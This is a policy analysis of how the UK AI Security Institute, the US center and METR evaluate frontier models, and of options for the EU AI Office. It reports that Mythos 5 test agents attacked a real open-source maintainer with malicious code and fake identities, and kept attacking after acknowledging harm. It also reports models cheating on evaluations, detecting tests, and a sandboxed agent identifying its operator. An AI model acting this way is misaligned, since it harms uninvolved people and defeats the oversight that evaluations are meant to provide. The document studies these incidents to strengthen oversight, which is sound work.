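The British government set up AISI in November 2023, about two months before the Commission decided to create the AI Office. AISI said its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. Transformer reports that it had about 90 technical staff out of roughly 250 by August 2025. The AI Office has a few dozen technical staff at most, and they also have to enforce the AI Act.

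Money explains part of the difference. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US center's $10 million budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI now has around $80 million a year.

AISI can also pay more than the civil service normally does, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) note that its salaries are below those in the private sector. The government also lets AISI recruit foreigners for many technical jobs, and deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government", as its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer.

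Hiring technical leaders early probably helped AISI too. Within a year of opening, it had Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind as chief scientist and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Researchers may be more willing to take a pay cut to work for someone whose research they already know. The AI Office, by contrast, hired its first specialists before its lead scientific adviser.

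AISI still buys outside help despite its size. In July 2025 its parent department awarded Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and AI autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the official notice, records 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%. The contract is worth more than the AI Office's estimates for cyber offence and loss of control combined (€3.8 million). AISI's large in-house team gives it more people who can check its suppliers' work.

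### What AISI has found

AISI has often had access to models before the public did. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In November 2025 it reported on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while the Commission was still trying to get access to the model.

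Some of its most useful results concern cyberattacks. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long series of steps, as a human intruder would. According to AISI, Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models in these simulations, and GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the attacks from start to finish.

AISI also measured how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters to the AI Office because a provider can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Any public body can also do this kind of research without asking a company for special access.

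Other work has exposed weaknesses in companies' safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual accounts of AISI's parent department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, though the number doesn't show how serious they were. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and showed that it worked against the best-defended systems. The developers had either missed these weaknesses or failed to fix them.

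AISI has also found problems with the kind of testing it does. Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent can use on a task. AISI found that raising this limit changed how difficult the tasks agents could solve were, and how fast frontier AI seemed to be improving. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Developers can afford more computing to deal with both problems, by running longer tests and checking more of the results. Anthropic says that when it searched past tests for break-ins by its models, it had Claude review all 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. A public body would struggle to check tests on that scale unless the developer paid for the computing.

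AISI's access to unreleased models depends on companies' goodwill. The institute works with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under voluntary agreements, some of them between the companies and the British government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has been under threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposed new safety practices but said it didn't want to make them compulsory.

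AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill could tempt it to go easy on them, but it does publish unflattering results. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI has held back anything worse.

AISI's findings can also go out of date quickly. When AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, the UK government said that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the institute's tests, but one did seven months later.

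### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

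AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs, agents went beyond their task and took action against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
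|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also made a mistake in the prompt for some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct.

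AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm. But the agents had been acting on the internet since 25 July. The alert came from general network security monitoring, and nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran.

AISI's research was keeping up with models' abilities, but its own security was not. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It had some warning in April, when an agent it had put inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, worked out which organisation was running it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

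The institute has since restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and started designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it made these changes. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most testing around the end of September, about nine weeks after the incident.

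Private testers have made similar mistakes, as the break-ins during Anthropic's own tests showed. For the AI Office, the risk would be greater if the Commission used its power to make a provider switch off logging during an evaluation. The provider might then be unable to detect an attack in progress, so the Office or its contractor would have to watch for one.

### Investigating the incident

AISI then studied why Mythos 5 had attacked. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have sincerely believed that they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

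During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, using simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be acceptable.

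With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in a safety test.

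That suspicion makes safe testing harder. A test on the open internet can hurt people, but a sealed simulation may show only how a model behaves when it detects that nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from these results because it detected the simulation too often. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model labels its surroundings fake, since Mythos 5 also labelled real people fake.

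It is unclear whether AISI found a fault that Anthropic had missed. AISI discovered the attack by accident, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins from its own tests three days later. The later investigation is better evidence of the institute's skill. Anthropic analysed the incident independently, and the two organisations compared their findings. Järviniemi and colleagues could also read the full reasoning of every model they studied, from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer is unlikely to get that access from a competitor, so a trusted public body may be better placed than any single company to tell whether a problem is industry-wide.

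### The US center

The American center, part of the Commerce Department, has had three names in about two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its funding is $10 million a year, only about three times what the AI Office pays outside contractors annually under its safety tender.

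In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The center has lost other staff, according to the Associated Press.

Like AISI, the center depends on companies' cooperation. Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it and follow the government's guidelines on testing. In September 2026, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't explained how it will check that they comply.

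The center ran several of its published tests jointly with AISI. After the two tests of unreleased models in 2024, they evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in the summer of 2026 and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models. The center then stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which could happen even if the center becomes less independent.

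The center has stopped publishing, but it may still be testing models and its staff may still be giving companies useful private advice. Nobody outside can check whether it is finding faults or finishing its tests before models are released. OpenAI is among those who want it to have more money and support, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain the shortage.

The AI Office is also part of a political executive and can keep its evaluations secret, so outsiders might not notice if the Commission dropped a case for political reasons.

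### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what skilled outsiders can do with unusually good access. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

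METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are.

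Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 with the addition of newer internal models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The outsiders' result was therefore close to Anthropic's own.

Access to internal models mattered because it affected what analysts could conclude about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, so an equally skilled analyst without the internal data could have reached the wrong conclusion.

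Reviewers also needed the skill to assess a developer's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how unreliable such answers can be. A reader with all of Anthropic's data but no knowledge of survey methods might have missed these faults.

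METR had both the skill and the access it needed to review Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

This work was too slow to influence decisions made in July. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and METR estimates that time horizons double in about that time. An early warning is much less useful if outsiders confirm it only after time horizons have doubled.

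METR could see the information that Anthropic redacted for readers. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it.

The AI Office could staff a project of this size. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year's work for one person, although METR's staff also had years of experience with similar measurements. The Office might find it harder to get the same evidence, because the AI Act's exemption for research and development could give a provider grounds to withhold data about unreleased models, and METR's conclusion was convincing because it covered such models. The Office would also have to keep a provider's secrets, so its published findings might be as hard to check as METR's.

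### Empty posts elsewhere

Governments can also fall behind by leaving approved jobs unfilled. The Pentagon has had an office for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers a report by the US government's audit office. The office doesn't test frontier models, so its vacancies are little evidence about technical skill. But they show why the AI Office's 40 advertised jobs shouldn't count as capacity until people are doing them.

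The national authorities that enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems are harder to assess. The Commission's incomplete list of national contact points is a poor measure, because a country can have a contact point but no specialists, or specialists who are waiting for a formal appointment. A count of each authority's technical staff would be much more useful.

### Where public bodies match developers

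The table applies the four tests to each organisation.

| Test | AISI | US center | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a developer's measurements | Partly: analysed the same incident as Anthropic | Unclear | Yes: its estimate was close to Anthropic's |
| Finding faults | Yes, in models' safeguards and behaviour | Unclear since it stopped publishing | Yes, in two Anthropic risk reports |
| Finishing before release | Sometimes | Sometimes in 2024, unclear now | Not for the models it reviewed at Anthropic |
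| Access and computing power | Very good access to some models, less computing | Voluntary access, small budget | Extensive internal data, computing from companies |

AISI has shown that a public body can test models' cyber skills, get past their safeguards and investigate a serious incident to a standard close to the developers' own. METR isn't a public body, but its work suggests that a government could also examine a company's internal research with only a few people, if they were skilled enough and the company gave them access to its records.

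No public body has shown that it can follow frontier models throughout their development. AISI and METR see particular models or records for a limited time, while a developer's staff can watch a model for months and rerun a test whenever it changes. The July break-ins happened during testing, before an evaluator doing only a final check would have been involved. Public bodies also haven't shown that they can examine every important model in time, and a single failure can set them back by weeks, as AISI's nine-week pause shows.

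The British example weakens the claim that governments can't attract enough specialists, but it doesn't prove that the AI Office could do the same. AISI had more money, fewer restrictions on whom it could hire and no law to enforce. Its lack of legal power may even have helped, because a company risks little by showing AISI a worrying result, while showing the AI Office the same result may give it evidence for a fine. The Office can demand documents, but engineers may talk to it less openly than Anthropic's did to METR.

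## What could close the gap, and who favours what?

In November 2026, two groups that advise the Commission on science and ethics wrote in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that Europe must become better able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The think tank CFG also wants Europe to have the technical capacity to evaluate frontier systems itself. People disagree more about how the AI Office should get this capacity, and some think it should stay small and rely mainly on the companies.

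### More staff

Axel Voss wanted the compliance and safety units to have over 200 people by the end of 2025. His benchmark was the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which Commissioner Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200 people by the same date. Voss argued that the AI Office needs experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, and that they have to work as fast as the technology develops.

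The comparison is inexact because the platform team supervises more than 20 very large platforms and search engines, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. But the platform team doesn't have to work out how to test whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

The two units have just over 70 staff, so reaching 200 would take about 130 more. The table uses the lowest and highest salaries in the Office's 2025 job adverts, and the full cost of €150,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist.

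| Assumed annual cost per person | Annual cost of 130 people |
|---|---|
| $55,000 (lowest advertised salary) | $7.2 million |
| $120,000 (highest advertised salary) | $15.6 million |
| €150,000 (salary and overheads) | €19.5 million |

Even €19.5 million is only about a quarter of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget.

Finding the people would be harder than paying them. If 70% of the recruits were technical, as in the public bodies that oversee aviation and medical devices, the Office would need about 90 more technologists. It hired 27 in 2024. At that rate, recruitment would take more than three years, even if nobody left. Voss could reply that this is a reason to start early, and that lawyers and case managers are easier to find. They could at least take over the paperwork specialists now do. The 40 jobs planned for 2027 would cover less than a third of the increase Voss wanted.

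### Different pay and contracts

The Commission could also try to make the jobs more attractive. A moderate pay supplement for scarce skills would probably achieve more than a few very high salaries. Paying ten senior specialists €500,000 a year each would cost €5 million, as much as 33 ordinary specialists. The recruits would earn far more than the officials supervising them, but still less than the best-paid staff at AI companies. The UK institute has hired far more technologists than the AI Office without matching those companies' pay.

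Longer contracts would cost less. EU agencies can already offer contract agents an open-ended contract after two fixed-term ones, but specialists in the Commission's own departments have to leave after six years. Some people's knowledge would go out of date, but the Commission could deal with this by making the first contract three years instead of one and offering permanent jobs only to people whose skills it still needs.

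Recruiting outside the EU may not require a new law, because EU staff rules let the Commission authorise exceptions to the citizenship requirement. Some officials would worry about giving foreigners access to sensitive files, and the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers want Europe to depend less on non-European actors. But the Office already pays American contractors and takes advice from panel members outside the EU, and a British contract agent working under the Commission's security rules would hardly be a greater risk than they are.

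A more ambitious idea is a separate institute, which would cost around $80 million a year if it matched the UK's in scale. CFG's proposal for a European "Frontier AI Initiative" calls the early UK institute a partial template for an organisation with a strong purpose and agile structures. It also recommends less decision-making by consensus. CFG proposes a research institute, not a regulator, so the Commission would still have to decide on fines. The EU would then have one body that tests models and another that acts on the results. France had this arrangement for nuclear safety until it merged the two bodies in 2025.

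A new agency would also go against current thinking in Brussels. Experts whom Commission President von der Leyen appointed to advise on the civil service want fewer agencies, according to Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026). They also want to open senior posts to outsiders, which could help the AI Office. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that they criticise a culture that punishes failed experiments more than inaction. Such a culture gives managers little reason to risk an unusual appointment.

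According to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*, the experts' report feeds into a review of how the Commission works, the first on this scale for 25 years. Commissioner Piotr Serafin is due to make recommendations by the end of 2026. If he proposes no changes to specialist pay and contracts, the Office may wait a long time for another chance.

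### Making the companies pay

The Digital Services Act shows how AI companies could pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest online platforms and search engines and divides it among the companies that run them, mainly according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

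Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled both fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the fees in force temporarily so the Commission could correct the mistake. The mistake was procedural, so the ruling doesn't prevent the EU from charging AI companies a similar fee, but lawmakers would have to add it to the AI Act and specify the formula carefully.

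They shouldn't copy the formula as it stands. Meta complained that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have, and leave the others with a larger share. This would be a much bigger problem for AI. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's stock market filing in October 2026 showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of that came from changes in the value of financing instruments, but the company would still have lost about $8 billion without them, so its fee would be zero either way. A company with a €100 billion profit could pay up to €50 million, more than twice the cost of Voss's 130 recruits.

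A cap based on revenue would avoid this. For example, 0.05% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of the year is about $8 million. Counting users would also work badly for models, because many people use a model through another company's product. Dividing the bill by the computing power used for training, or by sales in the EU, might be fairer.

The usual worry about fees is that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it. This is a serious risk if the companies can choose whether to pay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that the leading AI companies fund a standards body, which would test models they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". A compulsory fee is safer, since a company can't withhold it after a bad result. The European Medicines Agency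 gets most of its income from fees and still refuses medicines. But there are so few frontier companies that the Office could lose a large part of its income if one left the EU market, so the EU budget should guarantee it a minimum income.

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund outside evaluators, because companies currently choose who assesses their models. The EU could use some of the income from a fee to fund evaluators in the same way.

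### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Hungary proposed a "Frontier AI Safety Team" of EU experts to work with companies while they develop and test models. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the experts could assess risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar proposals. But Tanács thinks that companies' voluntary promises are not enough, and that European countries would achieve more together than separately.

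Recent events support his point about promises. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Having changed its policy this quickly, Anthropic could also change it back.

One argument for placing evaluators inside companies is that they could find problems sooner. Taylor, whose US government team lacked the access to do this, compares it to making computer chips. A manufacturer that measures at every step can locate a fault while it can still be fixed, instead of learning only from the finished product that it has failed. In July, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by OpenAI's agent five days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test. An evaluator at OpenAI with access to the test records might have made the connection sooner.

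This approach also needs fewer people. Three evaluators at each of five companies would cost €2.25 million a year at €150,000 each, or €4.5 million if living in San Francisco doubled the cost. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of what 130 new contract agents would cost.

The AI Office is already exploring a version of the idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", which gives qualified outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants to discuss who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, how long they should stay and when a company may delay or remove parts of their reports. Unlike Hungary's team, these evaluators would have no power to stop a model.

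Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators embedded in AI companies to have no other significant business with those companies and to control what they write about them. They also want each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public. Under their conditions, evaluators would have the same access as senior staff doing similar work, be free to speak to the board, and keep their funding after an unwelcome finding. The signatories include people from FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI and METR, all of which work for the AI Office under its safety tender. These people signed in a personal capacity and know evaluation work well, but their organisations could also gain contracts for it.

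Even under these conditions, evaluators may come to identify with the company. They eat lunch with its engineers, hear its side of every dispute and may hope to work there later. Bank supervisors have had this problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks. After the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed its supervision and found that its staff were too deferential to the banks.

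The Office has suggested rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods before they can join a company they assessed. Rotation brings in newcomers who need time to learn a company's systems, but if one member of a three-person team left every six months, each would serve for 18 months and two experienced people would always remain. Someone in Brussels who has not met the company's engineers should also review the team's conclusions.

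The legal obstacle is larger, because the AI Act exempts research and development and most frontier companies develop their models in the United States. Hungary's plan to stop a model during development would therefore need a new law, and probably American cooperation. Evaluators could begin sooner if the companies agreed, or under Article 92 for models already on the market.

### Audits and shared testing

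Lawmakers could require an independent audit of every frontier model. The companies would pay most of the cost, and the Office would check the auditors. Governments are increasingly interested in compulsory checks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

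Companies prefer more flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise, but describes them as a supplement to companies' own assessments "where appropriate". The disagreement is largely about who decides when an audit is appropriate, and a company that decides for itself can skip the audit it would be most likely to fail.

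Few organisations could do the audits, and most of them already work with the companies. The AI Office has held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' skills and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). A legal duty would create steady demand for audits and attract new auditors. Starting with one or two risks, such as cyberattacks, would be sensible, because demanding a full audit of every model immediately would produce many superficial audits.

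Governments could also share the work. The EU belongs to an international network of ten testing institutes, which completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). If one institute specialised in cyberattacks and another in biology, neither would have to build every test. This would save money, but the AI Office can't simply pass on a company's secrets, and it can't count on partners whose governments may change their minds. Sharing test software and methods avoids most of these problems. The Office should still run the tests itself before using the results in a case.

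### Checking claims about computing and tests

According to Uuk's summary, the organisations behind the November 2026 open letter to the European Council want the EU to be able to verify the computing use and test results that providers report. They also want the EU to support the international "Technology Stability Board" for AI that Canada has proposed.

Computing use is the easier of the two to check. Training computation is roughly:

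C = N × F × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, F is the number of operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed the company achieves, and t is the training time in seconds. A company running 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% of full speed would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If a provider says its model is below the threshold, but its invoices show that it used all these chips for three months, officials should ask what the chips were used for.

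The explanation may be innocent, since the company could have trained several models or used the chips to serve customers. Officials would need the chips' activity records to find out.

Checking test results takes more work. The provider could record a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. Officials could then confirm that the provider released the same version it had tested. They could also choose some of the reported tests at random and either watch the provider repeat them or run them independently. A provider that doesn't know which tests officials will choose has a reason to report all of them honestly. Repeating tests would catch invented or selectively reported scores, but not a badly designed test, because it would give the same misleading result again.

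### Using AI to evaluate AI

AI could help a small team most with reading. Anthropic's review of 9.2 million test transcripts, for example, would have been impossible by hand. The AI Office could use a model to search a provider's answers for contradictions, compare two versions of a safety report or write the software for a new test. Models are still less reliable at designing the test.

The Commission's civil service advisers want to make such tools easier to adopt. EconoTimes reports that they want two or three departments to try out AI for internal work by the end of 2027, free from the normal procurement and compliance timelines. The AI Office would be an obvious candidate. Under the proposal, officials would remain responsible for anything the tools produced in their name.

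But the best AI tools come from the companies the Office regulates. Sending OpenAI's confidential documents to a model on Anthropic's computers would be unacceptable to OpenAI, and probably unlawful. A model might also rate its own developer's work too favourably, or miss flaws it shares with the model it is checking. And the Office would find it harder to order a product off the market if it couldn't work without that product.

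The Office could avoid some of these problems by running models with downloadable weights on the Commission's own computers. These models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, and reading documents doesn't usually require the most capable model. The Office could also have models from two different developers check the same material and send any disagreements to a specialist.

Staff would still have to check samples of the AI's work. Suppose a model marks a large set of transcripts as harmless, and officials read 300 of them at random without finding a mistake. They can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the sample size). That is good enough for many purposes, but with 9.2 million transcripts, an error rate just under 1% could mean some 90,000 mistakes, and even one of them might be a missed break-in. AI would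 therefore let a small team cover much more evidence, but would give it little assurance that nothing serious had been missed.

### Keeping the Office small

Some people would rather build on the companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control risks. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, can change quickly enough to deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". These companies would benefit from lighter regulation, but they may still be right about the speed of change.

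Singer, Ziosi and colleagues give a more independent version of the argument in their report on California's law. They acknowledge that waiting too long to regulate may expose people to serious harm, but waiting also lets governments learn from the evidence companies disclose before writing detailed rules. A small office would cost less and leave more of Europe's few specialists free to make models safer.

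Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still rely on public bodies to verify the companies' claims, and they want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. So their approach justifies a small office only if someone else can check those claims.

Relying on frameworks also makes companies hard to compare, since each one chooses which decisions to explain. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the judgements companies have to make when developing a model, such as how to count refusals in a test or when to stop testing. Every company would have to explain its choice on each, but they wouldn't all have to choose the same thing. A few officials could maintain the list and spot a company that consistently chose the more convenient option. They would still have to take the company's word for what it had done, unless they could inspect the model or its records.
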